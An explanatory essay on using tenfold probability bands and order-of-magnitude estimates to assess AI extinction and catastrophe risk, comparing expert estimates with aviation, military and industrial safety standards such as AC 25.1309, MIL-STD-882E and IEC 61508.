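# Risk bands and order-of-magnitude estimates for AI risk

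## What a risk band is and what it can mean

A risk band is a range of probability or harm, with stated numerical edges, that an assessor treats as one category. Sorting risks into bands instead of calculating a value for each is called semi-quantitative risk assessment. In many bands, the upper edge is ten times the lower, as in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Safety engineers have used bands for aircraft and weapons for decades, and some researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence. One example is the likelihood table from the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA).

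An assessor might report that the risk of AI killing all humans within the next ten years is "low", between 1% and 10%, or 3%. These are a word, a tenfold band and a point estimate (a single number), and the same person could give all three at the same time.

A reader can use the word to rank risks. If the assessor calls some other risk "very low", the reader knows which of the two worries the assessor more, but not much else. A series of lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, shows how imprecise a word can be. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the risk remains "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses, according to the summary printed with the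 lectures. Those policies might bring the chance down to 40% or to 5%, and either could count as exceptionally high for an event of that size, so a reader cannot tell from the word how much the policies would reduce the risk.

A reader can use the band to compare the risk with one from another field and to do rough calculations at both edges. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% to 10% chance of killing everyone means 80 million to 800 million expected deaths (the probability times the number who would die). The 3% estimate gives 240 million, and it also allows comparisons too fine for the band. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic works if he means a tenth of a percentage point, say from 3.0%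 to 2.9%. A tenfold band doesn't show that improvement, because both numbers fall within it.

The danger with the point estimate is false precision, which means stating a number more precisely than the evidence supports. It is hard to picture evidence on human extinction that would favour 2.9% over 3.0%. Gowers's calculation does not need such evidence, because it uses an estimate of the change in risk, which can be the same whether the risk started at 3% or at 30%.

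### Probability, severity and units

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%. It can summarise a count, such as 12 failures of a part in a million flights. An event that can happen only once, such as extinction, has no count to summarise, so its probability expresses how strongly an assessor expects it. Severity is how bad the harm would be, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety standards treat the level of risk as a combination of probability and severity. Extinction has a fixed severity, so a probability band gives almost all the information about its level of risk. The damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks can range from trivial to enormous, so an assessor also needs a scale for severity.

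Every probability also needs an exposure unit, which is the period or activity it covers, such as a flight hour, a year, a task or a system's lifetime. If the 3% risk above is spread evenly over the decade, it comes to about 0.3% a year. The same risk therefore falls in the 1% to 10% band when stated per decade and in the 0.1% to 1% band when stated per year.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two estimates differ by two orders of magnitude when one is a hundred times the other. Tenfold bands suit a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal ratios and 0.1%, 1% and 10% are evenly spaced. On a linear scale from 0% to 100%, 0.1% and 1% would be very close together. The midpoint of a band also depends on the scale. For a band from 1% to 10%, it is 5.5% on a linear scale and about 3.2% on a logarithmic one.

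IEC 31010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on risk assessment techniques, covers qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures. Qualitative measures use words or ranks, which assessors often combine in a grid of likelihood against consequence. Quantitative measures are calculated values, for example from a probability distribution over possible losses. Semi-quantitative measures, which include risk bands, fall between the two. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows all three, and Ziosi and colleagues quote its examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a grid of the form "X-Y%" against "X-Y EUR damage". The boundaries are loose in practice, and the Code calls the last example quantitative even though a grid of numerical ranges is semi-quantitative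 by the definition used here.

### Three meanings of "1% to 10%"

A band can stand for a rounded best estimate, for one assessor's range of uncertainty, or for the spread among several assessors. The printed range looks the same in all three cases. The difference matters if, for example, a funder rejects any project with an extinction risk of 5% or more and an assessment gives the risk as "1% to 10%".

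If a band is a rounded best estimate, the assessor has a specific number in mind, perhaps 3%, and a funder can ask for it. The band doesn't show how confident the assessor is. Someone who would bet heavily on 3% and someone who only slightly prefers 3% to 30% would choose the same band. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave the BBC a rounded estimate of this kind. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". His number falls on the border between two tenfold bands, 1–10% and 10–100%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave ">10% within the next decade" in the post behind CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than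 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His range has only a lower bound, so it includes both 11% and 95%.

If the band is one assessor's range of uncertainty, asking the assessor for a more exact figure does not help much. The assessor thinks the chance is nearer 1% or nearer 10% depending on which account of AI development is right, and does not yet know which is. Reducing the range to a single number requires an assumption about how the weight is spread across it. An even spread on the ordinary scale gives an average of 5.5%, and the funder must refuse the project, while an even spread on the logarithmic scale gives about 3.9%, and the project goes ahead. A careful assessor would also state their confidence in the range, since a range that should contain the right answer nine times in ten is a stronger claim than one that should contain it half the time.

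Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the distribution matters more than the average, and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. This is right when a funder can wait and learn. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, research that tells the two worlds apart would change the funder's decision, whereas there is nothing comparable to learn if everyone already knows that the risk is 5.5%. The argument seems wrong for a single take-it-or-leave-it bet, because the total risk is 5.5% in both cases.

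A band can also show the spread among several assessors, which is different from one person's uncertainty. If two assessors say 1% and two say 10%, all confidently, the average is 5.5%, which none of them believes. It is more useful for a funder to ask what the two pairs know or assume that differs, and whose judgment deserves more trust. A fifth assessor can widen this band but never narrow it, whereas further evidence usually narrows one person's range. Real spreads are wider than in this example. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of researchers' answers ran from 1% to 25%.

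Probability ranges are often published without an explanation of whether they reflect uncertainty the forecasters share or disagreement among them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a "35-65% probability" that AI able to automate virtually all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026). As reported, that range could reflect either.

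### Geoffrey Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution and a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has publicly switched between these meanings. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but Irving immediately adds, "I'm not claiming precision". He says he gives the number to highlight that several fundamental debates about the future and safety of AI remain unresolved.

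The 50% began as a range. In Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report that relays the British Express, he recalls that some years ago he settled on 10% to 90% and did not feel well enough calibrated to narrow it further. He then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle, which turned his own range of uncertainty into a rounded best estimate. This account has passed through another newspaper and a translation, so its exact wording is not very reliable, but the outline is clear enough. The essay explains the estimate by pointing to disagreements in the field, which is close to the third meaning, the spread among assessors.

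In the same report, Irving expects that the chance will neither fall below 10% nor rise above 90% before it is settled whether humanity survives. Here he uses the same band edges to predict how far later evidence will move his estimate, which is a separate claim from how unsure he is today.

The middle of the range also depends on the scale. The midpoint of 10% and 90% is 50% on an ordinary scale and 30% on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic rule gives inconsistent answers here, because the chance of survival also ran from 10% to 90%. Its midpoint would be 30% too, but the two chances must add up to 100%. A scale of odds avoids this problem. The odds run from 1:9 to 9:1, and their midpoint in ratio terms is even odds, so 50% is a defensible choice. But a reader who sees only "50%" can't tell whether it is Irving's midpoint of a wide range or an estimate based on good evidence that the chance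 really is even.

### The case for a middle path, and the case against

The argument for risk bands is that AI lacks the failure statistics other industries use to calculate risk, but decisions about AI still need magnitudes that people can compare. According to this argument, assessors should therefore give coarse ranges, which keep the benefits of numbers without claiming more than assessors know.

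The premise about statistics is strong for the gravest risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that the absence of relevant historical data hinders measurement of loss of control over AI. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving gave a reason to doubt that existing data would carry over. He expects a shift when models pass human level, and said, "None of the data you have is on that distribution." His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racist answers but readily wrote racist poems. The premise is weaker for cyberattacks, since modellers can start from how often attacks succeed without AI and estimate what AI adds.

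Few people dispute that decisions need estimates of how large risks are. Even *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay against using such numbers, grants that governments must prioritise and that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously be a top priority. But prioritising means comparing risks across fields and dividing up resources, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores used for these purposes can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

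The premise about coarse ranges is the weakest. The same essay, first published in 2024, argues that estimates of extinction risk from AI "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification", because no validated method supports them. The essay criticizes point estimates, but the objection also applies to bands. An assessor with no method for choosing 3% has no obvious method for choosing "1% to 10%" over "0.1% to 1%". A band claims less than a point estimate, but it is still a numerical claim that a policymaker would have to justify to the public.

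The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra strongly disagrees with the essay about the risk itself, but in *Science and speculation* (2026) she is more sympathetic to it than most people who share her worries. She compares science to a court that throws out informative evidence so that it can build on facts everyone can accept. Excluding that evidence delays conclusions. Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, ninety-four years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Defenders of bands can argue that a rough range now is more useful than a number that meets scientific standards but arrives too late.

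The rival claim is that wide bands hide disagreement. Estimates of 1.1% and 9% differ eightfold but would be in the same band on a tenfold scale. The problem is worse at the top, where much of the best-known public argument about AI extinction risk would fit in the band from 10% to 100%. That band includes Irving's 50%, his entire earlier range, and the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hinton's 10% is on its lower edge.

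Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. One commenter on Hanania thinks a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would prompt very similar policies. If so, a scale that blurred them would do little harm. Somebody weighing the risk against the benefits of AI would care about the gap, which amounts to more than a billion expected deaths. Whether it matters also depends on where the edges of the bands fall. Tenfold bands with edges at 3% and 30% would separate Hinton from Irving, but would put Hinton in the same band as somebody who says 4%.

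## Choosing the width, edges and units of the bands

The designers of a scale decide where to put the edges of the bands, how to space the bands, how wide to make them, where to stop at each end, and what period or activity each probability covers. They make these choices before anyone assesses a risk, and each choice affects the results.

### Equal steps or equal ratios

Dividing 0% to 100% into five equal bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) works poorly for catastrophic risks, because most of them fall in the bottom bin. A 1-in-10 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance both land there, although the first is 100,000 times the second. Reducing a risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million would therefore leave its rating unchanged, while reducing one from 21% to 19% would change it. Equal bins work for questions like whether it will rain tomorrow, where the answers spread over the whole range.

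Unequal bins have the same problem if the lowest one is too wide. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) gives an example likelihood scale for AI in which level 1 means a chance below 1% and level 5 a chance above 90%. Severity also runs from 1 to 5, with a fatality at level 5, and assessors multiply the two levels to rank the risks. A 1-in-200 chance of a fatality and a 1-in-200-million chance would both score 5.

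On a scale of tenfold bands, the 1-in-10 risk and the 1-in-a-million risk are five bands apart. Tenfold bands need a longer scale, though, with six bands to cover the range from 100% to one in a million and nine to reach one in a billion. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) notes that people find a scale with few levels easier to use, while one with many levels is closer to a continuous measure. It also cites findings that people avoid the ends of a scale, which can be a reason to add a level more extreme than the existing ones.

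### The top band

The top band of a tenfold scale runs from 10% to 100%, so it includes both a 10% and a 95% chance of extinction. The corresponding chances of survival, 90% and 5%, would fall in different bands. The grouping therefore depends on whether assessors rate the harm or its absence, as does the midpoint of Irving's range.

Log-odds remove this asymmetry. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

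$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1:9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 4.60 |

In natural log-odds, the step from 90% to 99% is 2.4, the same as the step from 1% to 10%. On an ordinary natural logarithmic scale, the first step is only about 0.1.

To make bands of equal width in log-odds, a designer multiplies the odds by ten at each edge. Odds of 1:1,000, 1:100, 1:10, 1:1, 10:1 and 100:1 correspond to probabilities of about 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Below 10%, these bands are almost the same as ordinary tenfold bands, because odds and probability are nearly equal when both are small. Above that, four bands replace the single band from 10% to 100%, which puts 10% and 95% two bands apart.

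The width of these bands also corresponds to a fixed strength of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a finding that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not multiplies the odds by ten, which moves any estimate up by exactly one band's width. An estimate of 1% becomes about 9%, and an estimate of 50% becomes about 91%.

An assessor converts a log-odds value *z* back into a probability by calculating 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) applies this formula to a combined score for factors such as attackers' motivation and a system's exposure. The result is strictly between 0 and 1, so no finite score can represent certainty or impossibility.

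The highest of these bands add little when the decision depends on expected harm. A 91% chance of extinction means about 7.3 billion expected deaths, and a 99% chance means about 7.9 billion, which is less than a tenth more. Splitting the 10% to 100% band at 50% and 90% would capture most of the useful distinctions with numbers readers already know.

### Tenfold or fivefold

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, uses narrower bands. According to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), its five likelihood scores stand for chances of less than 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and more than 25%. The upper edge of each of the three middle bands is five times the lower edge.

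Fivefold bands separate estimates of 1.1% and 9%, which a tenfold scale puts in the same band. They also reduce the rounding error slightly. If a reader takes the logarithmic midpoint of a band as the estimate, the assessor's number can differ from it by a factor of up to 3.2 with tenfold bands and 2.2 with fivefold ones.

Narrower bands also create more apparent disagreement. Suppose two assessors' estimates differ by a factor of three and are equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. The estimates will land in different bands about 48% of the time if the bands are tenfold and about 68% of the time if they are fivefold. If people who have read the same evidence usually differ by a factor of three or more, many of those splits don't reflect a meaningful disagreement.

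The right width therefore depends on how good the evidence is. For accidents and natural hazards, British departments estimate a percentage from data, modelling and expert analysis, then convert it to a score, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The band summarises a finer number, and lines around each point on the published charts show the uncertainty separately. In CARMA's AI framework, moderately broad bands replace the uncertainty figures that assessors would otherwise have to work out, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). This saves a lot of work on risks without precedent, but it assumes much the same imprecision whether an assessor has good evidence or almost none.

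Comparing neighbouring bands can also mislead. The Cabinet Office describes a risk scored 3 as approximately five times more likely than one scored 2. That is true of the bands' midpoints, but risks of 0.9% and 1.1% also score 2 and 3, as do risks of 0.21% and 4.9%, which differ more than twentyfold.

The top band in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) runs from 25% upwards. It is somewhat narrower than the tenfold scale's top band but has the same weakness, since a score of 5 covers everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain". The government justifies starting the band as low as 25% by noting that all the risks it assesses this way are relatively improbable. Designers of a scale for AI can't assume the same, because several prominent experts put the chance of extinction above 10%. The register doesn't show whether its bands would suit AI, because the government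 classes AI as a chronic risk and assesses it by a separate method.

Bands of any width need exactly defined edges. Krisper criticises the exposure scale in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, because one class covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and the next covers those that occur "once a month or more often". A situation that arises eight times a year could go in either class. The choice matters because lowering one borderline score can drop a component to a less demanding safety class, which Krisper says halves the development effort. A band that runs "from 1% up to but not including 10%" avoids this ambiguity.

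### The floor, and whether "impossible" deserves a band

The register's lowest band includes both a 1-in-600 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance. Grouping them may be harmless for a local emergency, where neither would justify much preparation. But a 0.2% chance of human extinction means 16 million expected deaths, so the cutoff for the lowest band should be lower when the worst possible harm is greater.

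The bands in CARMA's framework continue down to 1 in 100 million. The next and final band starts at 1 in a trillion and has "provably impossible" as one of its examples. No band covers the four orders of magnitude in between, so an assessor with an estimate of 1 in a billion has to round it up or down. In the table that Wisakanto and colleagues use to combine likelihood with severity, rounding up gives a globally catastrophic harm a risk level of 6 out of 9, and rounding down gives it a 0.

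An assessor could reasonably mark impossible events separately, because a logarithmic scale has no zero and a proof is a different kind of evidence from a long record without accidents. But a proof about an AI system depends on assumptions about the code, the hardware and the people who run it, so an event it rules out may still be possible. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the proof contains an error or misdescribes the real system, and a 1-in-100 chance of disaster if it does, the chance of disaster from that source is one in a million.

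A better design would make the lowest band open-ended, such as "below 1 in 100 million", and record a proof and its assumptions in a separate note. Assessors should also need positive evidence to use that band, because being unable to think of how something could happen is weak support for a probability that low.

### Exposure units and time horizons

Aviation engineers often count failures per flight hour and military engineers over a system's lifetime, so their bands can carry the same label and mean very different things. Converting between periods takes one formula. If an event has probability *p* in each period, the chance that it does not happen in one period is 1 − *p*. If the periods are independent, the chance that it does not happen in any of *t* periods is (1 − *p*)^*t*. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

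$$P = 1-(1-p)^t$$

A risk of 1% a year comes to 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%, over 75 years. Multiplying 1% by 75 gives 75%, which is too high because it counts futures with two or more events more than once. Multiplication works well when the total is small. Over five years, it gives 5%, while the formula gives 4.9%.

A constant risk of 0.5% a year can fall in any of four tenfold bands, depending on the period. It moves just as far on a scale with the register's edges:

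| Period | Chance of at least one event | Tenfold band | Band with the register's edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.04% | 0.01–0.1% | under 0.2% |
| One year | 0.5% | 0.1–1% | 0.2–1% |
| Ten years | 4.9% | 1–10% | 1–5% |
| 75 years | 31% | 10–100% | over 25% |

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, recommends that a likelihood scale specify a time horizon. Stated horizons can still mislead if they vary within one chart. The UK Government rates accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious attacks over two, because malicious threats can change faster. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be 9.7%, and it would score 4. A flood and a cyberattack with the same score may therefore not be equally likely over the same period, although the government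 plots them on one grid for comparison.

The formula also assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose an assessor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% every year or zero every year. The chance in the first year is 1%, as before. Over 75 years, the chance is 78% if the yearly risk is 2% and zero if it is zero, which averages to 39%, compared with 53% for a constant yearly risk of 1%. An assessor who is unsure of the yearly risk should convert each possible value separately and average the results.

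The choice of unit matters most for software that runs many times a day. An AI system with a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious fault on each task will average one fault a day if it performs a billion tasks daily. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63% on a given day and practically 100% over a year. The risk per task falls in the gap near the bottom of CARMA's scale, while the risk per day falls in the top band. At higher fault rates the daily probability approaches 100% and is no longer informative, so an assessor should give the expected number of faults instead. Independence is a strong assumption when every copy of a system shares the same weaknesses. One unusual input that spreads widely could trigger thousands of faults in an afternoon after years with none.

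The probability of an event depends on the number of people or systems exposed as well as on the time frame. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record a time frame, such as one or five years, but the examples that illustrate their bands mix dice rolls, games of golf and calendar years. They place the chance that a random person is struck by lightning in a given year between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. Among 8 billion people, that means 800 to 8,000 strikes a year. The example in the next band down is the chance that a dinosaur-killing asteroid hits Earth in a given year, which is a probability for the whole planet. An assessor who compares an AI catastrophe with the lightning strike could easily confuse the chance that a particular person is harmed with the chance that anyone is.

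### What a band must state

For someone else to check a band against evidence or later events, it needs to come with:

- the event and the least harm that counts, such as "an AI-assisted cyberattack that kills at least 100 people";
- both numerical edges, and which band includes a value exactly on an edge;
- the exposure unit and the expected number of units, such as "per task, at a billion tasks a day";
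- the start and end dates, and whether the probability is for at least one event in that time;
- any conditions, such as "if the developer releases the model without further safeguards";
- whether the band is a rounded best estimate, one assessor's range of uncertainty (with a confidence level) or the spread among several assessors.

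## Probability categories in aviation and military safety standards

Aviation engineers state most of these details when they use a band. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliner designs. Its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), better known as AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. Engineers list the ways each system could fail, classify each failure by its effects, and show that it is rare enough for its class.

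### The civil aviation scale

| Severity | Typical effects | Most frequent category allowed | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
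| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The first three categories each span two orders of magnitude, or two tenfold bands. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same terms in its counterpart, AMC 25.1309. The training company Sassofia (2024) gives the same European limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The two scales became more similar in 2024, when the FAA added the hazardous class that Europe already had.

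The FAA also defines each category in words. An extremely improbable failure, for example, is one that nobody expects to happen on any aircraft of that type during the fleet's life. Whether this definition agrees with the numerical one depends on the size of the fleet. If a thousand aircraft fly 60,000 hours each, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 6% chance of happening at least once. With ten thousand aircraft, the chance is about 45%.

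The FAA describes each category limit as "on the order of" a given probability because data on component failures are rarely precise. A calculated probability can be up to twice the limit for remote failures and three times the limit for the two rarer categories, so 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still pass as extremely improbable. The FAA may accept larger excesses in individual cases.

The FAA is stricter about the exposure unit. For a fault that is dangerous only during landing, it tells manufacturers to divide the chance per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. If the fault has a 5 × 10⁻⁹ chance of occurring on each flight, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is too high even with the factor of three. Averaging over a ten-hour flight would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which would pass.

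### Where one in a billion comes from

British aviation officials developed the figure from work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. According to the FAA's history of the standard, they reasoned as follows:

1. The probability of a severe accident was about one in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, so such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷.
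3. An aircraft had at most about 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹.

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

The original Concorde standard capped the combined probability of all catastrophic failures at 10⁻⁷ and set no numerical limit for individual ones. Officials then found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results, so the British airworthiness requirements that followed gave each failure an equal share of the total. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, describes the same division.

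The one-in-a-billion figure therefore comes from dividing up a total risk that officials were willing to tolerate, not from measurement. Because the division is equal, the figure is only a rough guide to an aircraft's total risk. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would exceed the tolerated total threefold. An aircraft with only one, at 10⁻⁸, would fail the test even though its total risk was a tenth of the tolerated total.

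The FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept them because aircraft certified this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports the whole process, including engineering judgment and backup systems, so it is weak evidence that 10⁻⁹ itself is the right limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA also plans to apply the limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. The limit was derived by assuming that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and an air taxi may have more or fewer.

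### How engineers support such a small number

Engineers usually estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by combining the rates of failures that are common enough to measure. Suppose an aircraft has two separate control channels, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both occur in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If 1% of failures in one channel have a cause that also disables the other, such as a shared power supply, that cause alone contributes 10⁻⁷, so the real risk is about a thousand times the calculated one.

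The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. With very few exceptions, it also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, even if the calculated probability is below 10⁻⁹. A manufacturer can argue that a particular failure would not happen, but only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree. The FAA doesn't allow probability calculations in that argument.

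In other places, the FAA leaves out the numbers. It doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or maintenance staff. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirements, because evacuations vary too much to calculate how likely a given scenario is, and requires specific design features or reliability tests instead.

### The military scale

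The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, defines the military's probability categories in words. Programmes must use these definitions unless officials approve an alternative. An appendix gives optional example numbers.

| Level | Definition for a single item | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | likely to occur often in its life | 10% or more |
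| Probable | will occur several times in its life | 1% to 10% |
| Occasional | likely to occur sometime in its life | 0.1% to 1% |
| Remote | unlikely, but possible in its life | 0.0001% to 0.1% |
| Improbable | so unlikely that it may never occur in its life | below 0.0001% |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that designers have removed. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to this level, because the hazard still exists. This is a better use of a separate category than CARMA's "provably impossible" band, because it records a change in the design and isn't an alternative to a very low probability rating.

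The verbal and numerical definitions conflict if both refer to the life of the item. A "probable" event is defined as one that will happen several times in an item's life, but an event with a 1% to 10% chance of happening in that time will usually not happen at all. The appendix allows other exposure units, including years, flight hours, miles driven and missile firings, which can resolve the conflict. For example, a 5% chance each year would mean about three mishaps over a 60-year life, which matches the verbal definition. The Department of Defense requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, and readers need to check the unit before using the numbers.

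For example, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour is "remote" in civil aviation. Over an aircraft's life of 60,000 hours, its probability is about 6%, which is "probable" by the military standard's example numbers for the life of an item.

The military's "remote" level spans three orders of magnitude, while "probable" and "occasional" span one each. A fatal accident with a 1-in-2,000 chance and one with a 1-in-900,000 chance both count as remote, and the standard's risk grid rates both as "serious". The committee didn't have enough levels to move down one order of magnitude at a time, so it skipped from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, according to *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 presentation by a US Air Force official and an engineer at the defence company Raytheon (McAllister and Turner). The one-in-a-million boundary came from munitions work, where it had "seemed 'unapproachable'", whereas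 the civil aviation limit was based on an explicit calculation.

GlobalSpec's catalogue, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version. A larger revision seems to have been planned. In presentations to defence engineers, Green said in 2023 that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision, and DeLuca described in 2024 a joint working group tasked with updating it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a secondary summary, now includes AI and autonomous weapons among the hazards that engineers must assess. This widens the scope of the process but does not provide a method for estimating how likely an AI system is to fail.

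### Tenfold bands for safety devices

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, uses four tenfold bands called "safety integrity levels". They apply to the device that prevents an accident, such as an automatic shut-off valve. The bands have different boundaries for devices that operate rarely and for those in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the device is needed | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or continuous use |
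|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every ten years without a shut-off valve. A valve that fails 1 time in 200 reduces this to once every 2,000 years and falls in level 2. Tenfold bands are convenient here because each corresponds to a range of risk reduction. A level 2 valve makes an overflow 100 to 1,000 times less likely, provided its failures are independent of whatever causes the tank to overfill.

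The two columns roughly agree for a device needed once a year, though their numbers look very different. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 10⁻⁴ chance of failure each time the device is needed is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. The first figure is the upper limit of level 4 in the per-use column, and the second is the upper limit in the hourly column.

### Why software gets a different treatment

Hardware parts wear out or break at somewhat random times, so engineers can estimate their failure rates by observing many copies. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in the code is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. Because nobody knows when that input will come, it still makes sense to describe software failures with a rate, but engineers can't get that rate from the history of similar parts.

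The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in design. For a simple system, engineers can find errors by testing everything it does. A complex system may have too many possible states to test or even to list. In that case, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned set of checks that the requirements are right and that the design meets them. The checks must be more rigorous when the effects of a malfunction could be worse, but engineers don't have to convert the result into a failure rate.

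The Department of Defense says the probability of a software failure "cannot be based on historical data", so it categorizes software by how much control it has. Software that can operate dangerous hardware with no chance for anything else to intervene is in the highest control category, while software that only informs an operator's decisions is near the bottom. Engineers combine the category with the severity of a possible accident to get an index from 1 to 5. If the accident could be catastrophic, the autonomous software gets a 1 and the advisory software gets a 3. An index of 1 means the software needs the most demanding analysis and testing, not that an accident is likely.

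The standard's example criteria rate a known defect by the number of independent safeguards that remain. A defect that could cause a catastrophic accident is a high risk if no safeguards remain, serious if one does, medium if two do and low if three do. This scale is still coarse, but engineers can check the count against the design without agreeing on any probabilities. Its weakness is that a defect with three poor safeguards gets a lower risk rating than a defect with one excellent safeguard.

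IEC 61508 also calls for more rigorous software development at its higher levels. The assumption behind all three standards is that more rigour produces safer software. This is plausible, but an engineer cannot tell from it whether a given process makes a dangerous failure ten times or ten thousand times less likely.

### What testing can show

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that running software for a long time to see whether it fails cannot show that it meets the failure rates aviation requires.

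If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that software with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}}\approx 3\text{ billion hours}$$

That is about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce it to 340 years, as long as the test inputs matched those in real use. If the software failed, engineers would have to fix it and restart the test, because the fix could introduce a new error.

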